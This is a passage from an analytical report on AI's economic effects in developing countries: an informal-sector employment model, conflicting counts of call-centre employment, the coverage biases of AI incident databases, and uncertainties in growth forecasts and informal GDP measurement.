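Formal firms in the model produce goods that can be traded abroad, using equipment, workers and imported AI. Informal firms sell only at home and use nothing but labour, and each additional worker adds less output than the one before:

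informal output = productivity × (informal labour)^0.65

Workers move freely between formal and informal jobs, so both pay the same wage. If formal firms need fewer people, the workers they no longer need move into informal work. The extra labour lowers the value of an additional hour of informal work until it again equals the formal wage.

Much depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily formal firms replace workers with AI. If AI becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, firms use about 1.5 per cent more AI per worker when the elasticity is 1.5, and about 0.8 per cent more when it is 0.8.

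In the model's standard version, cheaper AI reduces formal employment only above a threshold of about 1.35, rather than 1 as one would expect. Cheaper AI lowers formal firms' costs, so they expand and invest, creating enough extra work to outweigh a moderate amount of replacement. The threshold rises to about 1.88 if consumers switch easily between formal and informal products.

The table shows the effects of a 1 per cent fall in the price of AI, in thousandths of the starting level, added up over 20 quarters.

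| | Elasticity 1.5 | Elasticity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal employment | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Informal employment | +0.5 to +0.6 | +1.1 to +1.3 |
| Real wage | +4.5 | +16.6 to +16.7 |

Informal employment grows in both cases. When AI complements formal workers, rising incomes increase demand for informal services, and higher wages encourage people to work more. Because formal and informal employment start at equal size, the informal share rises slightly even in this case. Montes-Rojas and colleagues conclude that complementary AI could narrow the divide between formal and informal work, but that conclusion does not fit these figures.

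Few of the extra informal hours come from displaced formal workers. With an elasticity of 1.5, formal work falls by 0.1 and informal work rises by about 0.55, so less than a fifth of the increase replaces lost formal work. The rest comes from people working more.

The outcome also depends on how easily people switch between formal and informal products. If they want the two in nearly fixed proportions, growth in formal output requires many more informal workers, and formal employment falls at first even when AI complements formal workers. If they switch easily, both kinds of employment grow, and formal employment can rise from the first quarter even with an elasticity of 1.5.

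In a different scenario, formal firms reorganise around AI but AI does not get cheaper. Formal workers lose income and buy less from informal sellers, so formal and informal employment both fall. Informal work therefore absorbs displaced workers only if enough customers can still pay for what they sell.

### How far the data support the model

Montes-Rojas and colleagues have no direct estimate of the elasticity for AI in Latin America. They infer a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6 from exposure scores, which do not show how firms respond to AI's price. The standard threshold of 1.35 falls inside that range, so the available evidence does not show whether cheaper AI would add or remove formal jobs. Estimates for ordinary machinery in American manufacturing are lower, between 0.5 and 0.7, but they may not apply to chatbots.

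In the South Asian advertisements, demand held up for teachers and fell for call-centre agents, which suggests that a single elasticity cannot describe all office work. Researchers also cannot calculate the elasticity from advertisements, because advertisements record neither the price of AI nor how much of it firms bought.

The researchers compare their results with ranges based on a study of local labour markets by the economist Gustavo de Souza. The growth in informal work and wages falls within these ranges, but the loss of formal work, 0.1, is below the range of 0.2 to 0.5. They present this comparison only as a check on the rough size of the effects. Their welfare calculation is harder to reconcile with the rest of the model, because it shows a negative contribution from informal labour income when AI complements workers, although both informal hours and wages rise in that case.

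The model contains no unemployment, so it cannot test whether displaced workers avoid it. Earlier research gives some support to the assumption that they do. Montes-Rojas and colleagues cite a 2022 model by Jaroslav Horvath and Guanyi Yang in which informality makes unemployment respond less to changes in productivity and interest rates.

A more serious limitation is the model's assumption that formal and informal work pay the same wage. In the model, a clerk who becomes a street trader loses no hourly pay, but in reality the clerk may lose most of it, along with any pension or sick pay. The model also leaves out undeclared clerks in registered firms, who work informally but compete directly with AI. It is useful for studying how formal and informal work affect each other, but it does not forecast how many people will lose formal jobs.

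### Call centres as a test case

Call centres are a good place to look for jobs lost to AI, because AI can answer many of the questions their staff handle and they employ millions of people in middle-income countries. Two recent counts seem to give conflicting results.

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts global call centre employment 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after no such falls since 2009. According to The Straits Times, the Philippine industry association IBPAP reports that the country's contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025. This raised their total by about 3.7 per cent, to 1.68 million.

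The two figures can both be correct because they cover different places. Suppose the world had 10 million call-centre workers at the peak, 1.6 million of them in the Philippines. A 5.3 per cent fall would mean 530,000 fewer jobs worldwide. If the Philippines gained 60,000, other countries lost 590,000, or 7 per cent of their total. Revelio finds that the decline began in high-income countries, which is consistent with this pattern.

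The different dates explain less of the gap between the two sources. Revelio's figures continue into 2026, after the Philippine count ends, so Philippine employment could have started falling since then. But Revelio also recorded declines throughout 2025, so the two sources differ on the direction of change even for the same year.

Definitions probably matter more than dates. IBPAP's category includes business process work such as healthcare administration, as well as customer calls. If a company replaces 1,000 telephone agents with 1,200 claims processors, an industry count rises by 200, while an occupational count shows 1,000 fewer telephone agents. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* counts 2 million Philippine call-centre workers in 2025. That is close to IBPAP's total of 1.9 million for the whole information technology and outsourcing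 industry, so the 2 million figure probably includes many people who don't take customer calls.

Revelio builds its workforce data largely from online professional profiles. A former agent who now sells food has little reason to update such a profile and may still appear as an agent, which would make the measured decline too small. Revelio also finds that, in middle-income countries, 10.8 per cent of agents who change jobs move into better-paid technical or customer roles, while half take other service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. People who turn to informal work are probably under-represented in these percentages for the same reason.

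### Automation and offshoring at the same time

Call-centre jobs can disappear from rich countries because AI does the work or because companies move it abroad, which AI can help them do. Fortune (2026) cites an earlier study in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 per cent. It also quotes the economist Emma Harrington, who sees a similar effect on trade in labour.

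Offshoring could also explain part of Huang and colleagues' results. If an American company moves its support desk to Manila, advertisements for support agents fall in the United States and rise in the Philippines. The fall in the United States looks like displacement by AI, while the new vacancies in the Philippines can hide jobs that AI has removed there. The estimated average effect in poorer countries could then be close to zero even if AI were replacing many of their workers.

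As South Asia's outsourcing industry rapidly adopted AI, its exports surged and younger workers with upper-middle skills lost jobs, according to a World Bank presentation (2026). An official who looked only at export revenue would miss those losses.

Growth in Philippine employment likewise does not rule out job losses from AI. If the contact-centre and business process segment would have grown by 6 per cent without AI, it would have ended 2025 with about 37,000 more workers than it did, but nobody knows how much it would have grown. The Philippine industry has cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million, but The Straits Times attributes this partly to an unrealistic original target. Proposed American restrictions on offshoring could also discourage hiring, regardless of AI's effects.

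Neither count includes people whom call centres would have hired if not for AI. If a graduate in Cebu can't find such a job and helps in a relative's shop instead, no company records a dismissal.

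## AI incident databases and unrecorded harms

AI incident databases collect public reports of harm involving AI. Researchers often use them to study harms that employment data can't show, such as a government wrongly refusing someone a benefit, an app locking out a driver, or a fraudster cloning a relative's voice to get at someone's savings. Two of the best-known databases are the AI Incident Database (AIID), which relies on people to submit cases, and an OECD monitor, which finds them automatically in the news.

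The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's incident monitor both contain few cases from Africa. Iradukunda (2026), in *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*, reports that between February 2020 and July 2026 African countries accounted for about 4.2 per cent of AIID records and 1.3 per cent of the OECD's. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's population. AI may do less harm there because fewer people use it, but the databases can't show whether this is true. They include a harm only if somebody notices it, connects it to AI and publishes it. The African share is about three times as high in the AIID as in the OECD's monitor, so it depends heavily on how each database finds its cases.

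### Volunteers, editors and a news feed

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database (AIID). In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) count 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some set up keyword alerts or use Google Translate to follow foreign news.

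Editors then decide whether the article describes an incident. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell them to look for a specific event in which AI helped to cause harm or nearly did. If a record of the event already exists, they add the article to it. The guide lists no separate country field, so a researcher who wants national totals has to work out locations from titles and descriptions.

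Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined the AIID's data from May 2024 and found that four named people had submitted about half of its 657 incidents. The Guardian, The Verge and The New York Times supplied the most articles. A similar database, AIAAIC, did record countries, and 46.9 per cent of its incidents were from the United States and 2.3 per cent from India.

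The OECD's monitor uses software for nearly every step. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service called Event Registry groups news articles into events and passes on those that mention AI. Language models sort these into incidents (AI has caused harm), hazards (AI could plausibly cause harm) and unrelated events. Another model uses three articles about each event to assign it a country. To find duplicates, the system compares the summary of a new event with the ten most similar summaries in the monitor, and a model checks whether they match. The system collects articles about an event for only four days, so a later article is likely to create a second entry.

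The OECD does not list the outlets or languages it covers, and its figures for the scale of that coverage differ. The methodology gives 150,000 articles a day, while another OECD page gives 150,000 news sources and more than a million articles a day.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds cases | volunteers and editors | software reading a news feed |
| Size in the first half of 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
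| African share, 2020–2026 | about 4.2% | about 1.3% |
| Country | in the title or description | label assigned by a language model |
| Duplicates | editors search existing records | a language model compares summaries |

By early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* contained about 19,533 entries, many of which describe no harm. One covers a forecast that advanced AI could cause asset prices to collapse, and another covers a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. An attack on Canadian government networks probably appears twice, once under Canada and once in an entry labelled only "United Kingdom". Entries like these would distort a count by country even if the news covered every country equally well.

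### Twice the harms and a fifth of the incidents

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a database as a series of filters. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, and keep a record of it. The record must then reach someone who reports it, and the database must pick up the report and accept it. In simplified form:

recorded incidents = harms × chance of being noticed × chance of being linked to AI × chance of being published × chance of being translated and entered

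Two invented countries show how quickly small differences multiply.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Noticed | 80% | 50% |
| Linked to AI, if noticed | 62.5% | 40% |
| Published, if linked to AI | 50% | 25% |
| Translated and entered, if published | 80% | 40% |
| Overall chance of being recorded | 20% | 2% |
| **Recorded incidents** | **200** | **40** |
| Decisions made with AI | 10 million | 4 million |
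| Harms per 10,000 decisions | 1 | 5 |
| Recorded incidents per 10,000 decisions | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Country B has twice as many AI harms as Country A, but each harm is only a tenth as likely to be reported, so Country B has a fifth as many recorded incidents. This tenfold gap builds up over several reporting steps, and at each step the chance in Country B is at least half that in Country A.

Dividing recorded incidents by the amount of AI use does not solve the problem. AI decisions are five times as likely to cause harm in Country B, but they look half as dangerous in the recorded figures. To correct this, a researcher would need to know the chance that a harm is reported, which nobody has measured for any poor country. If that chance is between 1 and 4 per cent in Country B, its 40 incidents could represent between 1,000 and 4,000 harms.

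A single record can also represent a very large number of people. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm among American users or failed to discourage it. They found two records for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but their estimate of the harms those records represented rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Some of the 2025 records cover many cases, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users.

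### What one editor found in Kosovo

One person's work can change the chance that a harm is reported. From May through July 2026, the AI Incident Database (AIID) added 148 records. About 15 concern Kosovo, which has about 1.6 million people, and about eight concern India, which has more than 1.4 billion.

Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election prompted a closer look at local news, and then a search for earlier cases that foreign media had missed. Atherton warns against treating such clusters of records as a measure of how often harm occurs. In the three months before, searches of Balkan news had produced several records of fake medical advertisements in Croatia and Bulgaria, according to Atherton's previous roundup. Most of those advertisements dated from 2024, so a chart of records by date of entry would show a sudden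 rise in the Balkans two years late.

The search also suggests that many cases are missing elsewhere. If an editor can find 15 cases in a country as small as Kosovo, a similar search in Nigeria or Indonesia would probably find many more, though only those that local journalists had covered.

Studies that use incident data usually acknowledge this bias without measuring it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) uses 1,331 incidents involving children from three databases, including the AIID and the OECD's. It does not record the country of each incident and cautions against reading its figures as global.

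### Poor households that an algorithm misses

Some harms rarely become news even where journalists are active. Governments and aid agencies can use mobile-phone records to predict which households are poor enough for cash payments. The World Bank discusses this method using Bangladesh as an example. A model learns from a sample of surveyed households how calling and spending patterns relate to poverty, then ranks everyone else. The model can miss a poor family that shares a phone with better-off relatives or has no phone.

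Suppose a programme has money for 10,000 households, exactly the number that are poor. If its algorithm gives 3,000 of the places to better-off families, 3,000 poor households never receive a payment. Nothing visible happens to them, and many may not know that an algorithm ranked them.

Researchers can find such errors by visiting a sample of households and comparing their living standards with the algorithm's ranking. The result would be a percentage, in this case 30 per cent of poor households missed. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a study that reports a pattern without identifying individual events is an "issue", not an incident. The AIID therefore leaves the best evidence of wrongful exclusion out of its incident count.

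It's also hard to tell how much of the exclusion AI caused. If officials previously chose recipients by a points system that missed 3,500 poor households, the algorithm has reduced the total by 500, even though it may have newly excluded some families. An incident record about one of those families could be accurate and still mislead readers about the programme.

The AIID's May to July records include a related case from South Africa, where facial verification failures reportedly disrupted access to social grants. Existing recipients notice when their grants stop and can complain together, but families that never got onto a list have no stopped payment to alert them. None of the 148 titles describes a household that an algorithm failed to select.

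### Drivers, couriers and data labellers

Delivery and ride-hailing platforms use software to set pay, assign jobs and suspend accounts. Company records such as Grab's can show what drivers earn through an app, but outsiders cannot see why an algorithm lowered a fare or closed an account. A suspended driver may not know whether software, a manager or a customer's complaint was responsible.

Under the AIID's rules, editors could record an algorithm's dismissal of a driver if a source documented the decision. A gradual pay cut is harder to record. If an algorithm lowers the earnings of 100,000 drivers by 3 per cent, the total loss may be very large, but there may be no single event for a journalist to report. Without identifiable decisions or transactions, editors would classify the pay cut as an issue rather than an incident.

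None of the 148 titles from May to July concerns pay or dismissal on such a platform. Atherton groups five of the records as economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms. All five involve companies operating in the United States, with subjects including layoffs at Meta and rents in San Diego. This is only one batch, and older records may include platform workers. The batch does mention a Filipino domestic worker, but as the victim of a scam that used a deepfake of Dubai's crown prince.

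Data labellers tag images, text and video to train AI models, or check the models' output. Some are paid little, and some have to look at disturbing material. The AIID's definition of an incident fits these conditions poorly because it requires AI to have helped cause the harm. If an employer underpays people to label photographs, the harm comes from the employer, and the AI system may not exist yet. The guide includes a specific warning to editors that collecting data for AI training is not enough to make an event an AI incident.

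The OECD's broader definition covers harm from the development of AI as well as its use, and includes breaches of laws that protect labour rights. Underpaying a data labeller could therefore count as an incident if it broke the law and a news outlet covered it. But labour law often excludes informal workers, so the same conditions might be a breach for a registered employee but not for a freelancer paid by the task.

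One AIID record from early 2026 does involve this kind of work. Meta's smart glasses reportedly exposed intimate footage of users to human reviewers in Kenya. The AIID's roundup groups the case with privacy harms, and the record's title describes the exposure of the footage, not how watching it affected the reviewers. A researcher who searched only for harm to workers could easily miss the record.

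Searching the OECD's monitor for "workers" has the opposite problem. The monitor applies that label to two South Korean actors shown as a couple in fake photographs, and to an Egyptian singer whose voice was cloned. They are literally workers, but a total that includes them is a poor measure of effects on pay or dismissal.

### Built for learning, used as statistics

The people who run the AI Incident Database compare it to databases in aviation and computer security, which record failures so that others can avoid repeating them. One well-documented case can be enough for this purpose. An agency planning facial checks for benefits can learn from South Africa's experience without knowing how many other countries have had the same problem. The database was not designed to estimate how common harm is. Atherton and McGregor warn against using incident counts to compare safety, and note that a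 lack of records is not evidence of a lack of incidents.

Some researchers work within these limits. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) compares similar incidents that did and did not receive a response, and avoids claims about AI harms in general. Mengesha and colleagues argue that under-reporting is so severe that even a database with some duplicates probably gives a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm. That is a fair argument for treating the world total as a minimum, once the OECD's hazards are removed from it.

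The defence is weaker for harms that the databases rarely contain. Scams and influence operations make up 52 of the AIID's 148 records from May to July. Iradukunda finds that most of the African incidents also involve deepfakes, scams and fraud, and suggests that such harms are easier to discover than those inside institutions. Readers can therefore learn much more about fake advertisements than about how an algorithm wrongly refuses someone a benefit.

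Some publications treat counts from the AI Incident Database (AIID) as statistics. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) presents them as a yearly world series. Readers could take a rising line as evidence that AI is becoming more harmful, even though the title includes the word "reported". *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, includes AIID counts in an index that it compares with AI use, but acknowledges that under-reporting probably outweighs the other biases.

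Comparisons of recorded incidents per use can mislead as AI spreads to poorer countries. Suppose AI causes one harm per 1,000 uses everywhere, and databases record 20 per cent of harms in rich countries but 2 per cent in poor ones. One million uses in rich countries produce 200 recorded incidents. If people in poor countries add another million uses, the total rises to only 220. Recorded incidents per use fall by 45 per cent, although the actual rate of harm has not changed.

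On the home page of its AI incident monitor, the OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share can fall when companies announce more products, even if the number of people harmed stays the same. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses the data more appropriately, to track how media attention moves between 14 themes.

### Complaints, audits and surveys of victims

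Governments could require companies to report incidents. Mengesha and colleagues find that, as of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had passed AI-specific requirements, and New York's apply from 2027. None guarantees that the public will see the reports. India has no comprehensive AI law, so *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) recommends adding incident reporting to its telecoms rules. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues for a hybrid system that also accepts reports from the public.

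Complaints records can include cases that no journalist covers. But people can complain only if they know that a decision has been made about them and have somewhere to challenge it. Informal workers may also avoid officials for fear of taxes or fines. If a programme wrongly excluded 3,000 households and 5 per cent of them complained, the agency would have 150 complaints. Opening an office in every district might raise that to 600, so the better-run programme would appear to do more harm.

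In an audit, investigators check a sample of an algorithm's decisions against independent information, such as a survey of household spending. They can find errors that the victims don't know about and compare the algorithm with the method it replaced. They need access to the system, which a government may not have if it bought the software from a foreign company. Audits also cover only the systems that somebody has chosen to examine.

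A victim survey asks a random sample of people whether they have lost a benefit, an account or money to fraud, whether or not they reported it. It can reach street traders and undeclared clerks, but respondents often cannot tell whether AI was involved. Someone who lost money to a caller may not know whether the voice was cloned. Surveys are also expensive, and many poorer countries already struggle to run regular labour-force surveys.

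Two incomplete lists can sometimes be used to estimate a total, a method epidemiologists call capture–recapture. Suppose a legal-aid office knows of 60 drivers whom an app wrongly suspended, a drivers' association knows of 50, and ten names are on both lists. The office's list then includes a fifth of the association's drivers. If it also includes a fifth of all wrongly suspended drivers, the total is about 300. The estimate will be too low if both organisations tend to hear from the same kind of driver, such as those in the capital. This problem would be severe in a comparison of the AIID with the OECD's monitor, because both rely mainly on news reports and are likely to miss any harm that no journalist covered.

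## Global growth forecasts and unmeasured output

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth combine measurements from the previous sections, such as exposure scores and adoption rates, with an estimate of how much AI saves. Errors in any of these inputs carry over into the forecast. Forecasting is also harder for countries where most people work informally, because their official GDP includes only a rough estimate of what informal businesses produce and sometimes misses a large part of it.

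### Hulten's theorem and the 0.66 per cent

Most of these forecasts use a result that the American economist Charles Hulten published in 1978:

gain in total factor productivity = share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

Growth in total factor productivity is output growth that more labour or capital cannot explain. Suppose a country produces $1,000 million a year, $50 million of it in tasks that AI affects, and AI makes those tasks 15 per cent cheaper. The country can now do the same work with $7.5 million less labour and equipment. If the freed workers and machines produce $7.5 million of output elsewhere, GDP rises by that amount, or 0.75 per cent.

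The theorem holds for small changes in an economy where people already work where they produce most. Few real economies fit that description, and the fit is especially poor where a clerk's alternative to a formal job is selling phone credit at the roadside.

The economist Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that within ten years American firms would find it profitable to use AI for tasks worth about 4.6 per cent of GDP, and that AI would make those tasks 14.4 per cent cheaper on average. Multiplying the two gives the figure quoted in the World Bank's *World Development Report*, a gain of 0.66 per cent over the decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

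Other economists use the same formula but get much larger gains because they choose different inputs. M. Ayhan Kose and Kersten Stamm report in the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) that estimates of the share of American tasks that AI will make more productive range from 5 to 15 per cent, and tripling the share triples the gain. The saving is just as uncertain. The studies the World Bank lists report effects from 6 to 88 per cent, depending on the task and what the researchers measured. The 88 per cent comes from a survey that asked software developers how productive they felt, while the largest effect in a randomised trial was 56 per cent.

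Acemoglu's figure already looks too low for the United States. It relies on experiments with models from 2023 or earlier. The World Bank cites a newer study in which, by 2026, AI had raised American labour productivity 2.2 per cent above a January 2020 forecast. The two figures are not directly comparable, because labour productivity also rises when firms buy more equipment, and AI's contribution is hard to separate from other changes since 2020. But the newer figure is more than three times Acemoglu's, and most of the decade his estimate covers is still to come.

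### From the United States to 52 countries

For its 2026 report, the World Bank scaled six sets of published estimates, including Acemoglu's, to 52 countries according to each country's exposure and current adoption. It found that the expected gains in advanced economies were more than double those in emerging and developing ones. Lower adoption accounts for two-thirds of the difference and lower exposure for one-third.

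Nayyar and colleagues' calculation uses employment figures from the ILO, exposure scores from a study of American occupations, and adoption data from the Anthropic Economic Index of September 2025. The largest part of the gap between rich and developing countries therefore depends on one company's records of its own users.

Neither the report's economy chapter nor the list of data sources names the 52 countries or explains how the World Bank set adoption for a country missing from Anthropic's records. Kose and Stamm's growth estimates cover 31 advanced and 52 developing economies, but the shared figure of 52 may be a coincidence, because the World Bank describes its 52 countries as including both advanced and developing economies.

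China matters most because it has the largest economy in the developing group and Anthropic publishes no figure for it. If China is one of the 52, the World Bank must have taken its adoption rate from another source. To account for the use of Chinese chatbots in a different chart in the same report, the Bank assumed that 53 per cent of Chinese internet users used ChatGPT. Microsoft estimated that 15.4 per cent of working-age people in China used AI in 2025. A forecaster who used the World Bank's figure instead of Microsoft's would calculate a much larger gain for China, even after adjusting for people who are offline.

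The World Bank must also have adjusted the adoption figures or averaged them over countries with unusually high use. Americans use Claude about 13 times as much per working-age person as Indians do, so multiplying by the raw figures would give India a far smaller gain than the published averages for developing countries.

The calculation also holds adoption at its current level, although the same report projects a more than tenfold increase in low- and middle-income countries over the next decade. The 52-country result is therefore better understood as an estimate of what today's use would produce than as a forecast for the 2030s.

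A further assumption is that every industry in a country adopts AI at the same rate. Suppose an economy is half offices, where AI could do 40 per cent of the work, and half farms, where it could do none. If 20 per cent of offices and no farms use AI, average exposure is 20 per cent and average adoption is 10 per cent. Multiplying these averages suggests that AI affects 2 per cent of the economy, but the true figure is 4 per cent, because all the users are in the half where AI is useful. The World Bank's own survey shows adoption clustering in information technology and professional services, so this assumption probably understates the gains.

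### What 3.6 and 4.9 per cent mean

The World Bank adds these gains to Kose and Stamm's estimates of potential growth, the fastest rate an economy can sustain without pushing up inflation. In the most optimistic scenario, annual potential growth in the 2020s rises from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent in developing ones. In the least optimistic scenario, potential growth in advanced economies reaches only 1.3 per cent.

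These figures cannot be averages for the 2020s. Kose and Stamm assume that AI starts to raise productivity in 2026, which leaves four years of the decade. Growth in rich countries would have to be 6 percentage points higher in each of those years to raise the ten-year average by 2.4 points. The World Bank probably added one year's gain to the average for the decade. If so, 3.6 per cent is the growth rate for a year in which AI has its full effect.

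Kose and Stamm present three scenarios. AI adds 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the first and 1 point in the second. In the third, world productivity growth reaches 2.7 per cent a year, compared with 0.8 per cent without AI. Kose and Stamm make the same assumptions for rich and developing economies. They describe the results as an upper bound because developing economies will probably gain less.

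The smallest of these additions, 0.6 points, is the median of estimates for the United States, according to Albert, Selcuk and colleagues (2026) in the World Bank bulletin *Global Monthly*. Applied to developing economies, it would raise their potential growth from 4.1 to 4.7 per cent. That is close to the 4.9 per cent in the *World Development Report*, even though the first figure comes from applying a median US estimate unchanged and the second from scaling down the most optimistic estimate. The two World Bank publications therefore differ widely on how much to scale down the expected gains for developing countries.

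### Models from the IMF, the OECD and the BIS

In *The Global Impact of AI*, published by the IMF in April 2025, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues model several regions linked by trade and investment and simulate how households and firms in each respond over time. They assume that a region's productivity gain from AI depends on how exposed its industries are to AI, how well prepared the region is, and how easily it can obtain data and technology. They estimate that AI's effect on growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would reduce the gap but not close it.

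In the model, AI has a large effect on services that countries do not trade with one another. This is plausible where hospitals, schools and offices provide most of those services. In a poor country, market stalls, minibuses and repair shops provide many of them, so the accuracy of the model's estimate of the gain would depend on whether the exposure scores describe such work correctly.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk* reports the IMF's January 2026 estimate that AI could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to global growth in the medium term, depending on how quickly countries become ready for AI and adopt it.

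An OECD paper, *AI meets trade* (2026), estimates gains in real income per person of 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year. Its model accounts for how people who don't use AI can still benefit from cheaper imports made with it, an effect Hulten's formula misses when forecasters apply it to one country at a time. But the estimates cover only OECD and G20 economies, which include India, Indonesia and Brazil but not Nigeria, Pakistan, Bangladesh or Ethiopia.

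Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, looked for AI's effect in growth data instead of predicting it. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* covers 56 economies and compares industries that differ in their exposure to generative AI. Many emerging economies gained less, partly because more of their output comes from low-exposure industries and partly because they were less prepared. *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2026), also published by the BIS, gives similar reasons for the differences between countries.

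Growth data are a useful check on forecasts that are otherwise calculated by multiplying assumptions together. But in countries with a large informal sector, much of the recorded growth is itself an estimate.

### How statisticians estimate informal output

GDP is supposed to include informal production, even food that families grow for themselves. When businesses keep no accounts, statisticians often estimate their output starting from the number of workers.

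Suppose a household survey finds a million tailors in a country, while registered firms report employing only 200,000. The other 800,000 are probably informal. If a survey of small businesses finds that each adds $1,500 of value a year, meaning sales minus the cost of cloth and other supplies, informal tailoring contributes $1.2 billion to GDP. Statisticians can check this estimate against how much cloth the country made and imported. If that is far more than the known tailors could have used, the estimate is probably missing some tailors.

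Surveys of small businesses are expensive, so years can pass between them. Meanwhile, statisticians extend the last result using data they can observe, such as population or the growth of registered firms. If informal tailoring actually grows by 2 per cent a year but they assume 5 per cent, their estimate will be a third too high after ten years. If they miss a boom in informal trade, the estimate will be too low.

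This method could also distort the evidence on AI. If AI helps registered firms grow and statisticians assume that informal businesses grew at the same rate, official figures will show a gain among informal businesses that never used AI.

A country may revise its GDP substantially when new surveys finally arrive. In July 2025, Nigeria's National Bureau of Statistics published a new series that moved the base year from 2010 to 2019. The 2024 economy was roughly $243 billion in the new series, about 30 per cent larger than in the old one. The previous revision, in 2014, raised the estimate for 2013 by 89 per cent. Informal output accounted for only part of the 2025 increase, because the bureau also improved its coverage of digital businesses, pension funds and other activities.

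### When 0.75 per cent becomes 0.525 or 1.125

An increase of 30 per cent means that the old Nigerian series missed about 23 per cent of the new total. By the same calculation, the series before 2014 missed 47 per cent. A GDP figure that omits 30 per cent of a country's output is therefore not an extreme case.

Suppose AI affects 5 per cent of such a country's measured GDP and cuts costs there by 15 per cent, close to Acemoglu's figures for the United States. The forecast gain would be 0.75 per cent. The gain for the whole economy also depends on how AI affects unmeasured output.

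| AI's effect on productivity in the missing 30 per cent | Calculation | Gain for the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 × 0.75% | 0.525% |
| Up 0.75% | 0.525% + 0.3 × 0.75% | 0.75% |
| Up 2% | 0.525% + 0.3 × 2% | 1.125% |
| Down 2% | 0.525% − 0.3 × 2% | −0.075% |

If AI has no effect on informal businesses, the country still gains the same number of dollars the forecaster predicted, but the percentage gain is smaller because the total is larger.

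A 2 per cent rise in informal output would require many businesses to benefit. If those that use AI well become 10 per cent more productive, they must account for a fifth of that output. A farmer who saves a harvest with a phone gains far more than 10 per cent that year, but the AI adviser in the Kenyan trial left weaker businesses worse off, so informal output could also fall. Nobody has measured the average effect for a whole informal sector, so the error could be in either direction.

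The correction applies only to output missing from GDP. Where statisticians have already included a good estimate of informal production, reducing the forecast by 30 per cent would correct for it twice.

### Weighting by jobs, wages or income

Missing output does not directly affect the World Bank's 52-country calculation, because the data that Nayyar and colleagues list for it include employment but not output or wages. The World Bank seems to have used each occupation's share of jobs in place of its share of GDP. These shares are close if all workers produce about the same amount, but in poorer countries output per worker varies widely. In Kenya, information technology, professional services and finance provided 2 per cent of jobs but 19 per cent of economic growth between 2006 and 2019, according to the World Bank.

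Other forecasters use wages, as Acemoglu did, assuming that employers pay people roughly what their work is worth. That works reasonably well in the United States, where most workers are employees. Farmers and traders who work for themselves have an income but no wage, so a forecast based on employees' pay gives them no weight.

A hypothetical country of 100 workers shows how much the choice matters. Ten office employees earn $6,000 each, ten factory employees earn $3,000 each, and 80 self-employed farmers and traders earn $1,500 each. AI can do 40 per cent of the office work at 15 per cent lower cost and does not affect the other workers. Leaving aside income from capital, the gain is the office workers' share multiplied by 6 per cent (40 per cent of 15 per cent).

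| Weight | Office workers' share | Forecast gain |
|---|---|---|
| Number of jobs | 10% | 0.6% |
| Employees' wages | 67% | 4.0% |
| All earnings, including self-employment | 29% | 1.7% |

The last row is the best estimate. Counting jobs gives about a third of it, and counting wages more than twice as much. Since informal workers are mostly self-employed or badly paid, the size of both errors depends on how many a country has. Rich countries have few, so weighting by jobs probably overstates the gap between rich and poor countries.

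Statistical offices could reduce this error by publishing self-employment earnings by occupation. Like informal output, these earnings are hard to measure because many owners do not know their own sales.

### Counting readiness twice

The IMF's AI Preparedness Index scores 174 economies on their digital infrastructure, skills, regulation and institutions, using data from 2023. It helps forecasters who have no adoption data or who want to predict how quickly adoption will rise. But if a country's adoption rate is already low because it has poor infrastructure and few skilled workers, multiplying that rate by the index counts those weaknesses twice.

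Suppose people in one country use AI a quarter as much as Americans do, and the country's readiness score is 60 per cent of the American one. With equal exposure, its gain from current use should be about a quarter of the American gain. Multiplying by readiness as well reduces the forecast to 15 per cent of the American gain, which is 40 per cent too low. The readiness adjustment is justified only if firms in less prepared countries also get less out of AI once they use it. That is plausible, but a forecaster would need separate evidence of how much less.

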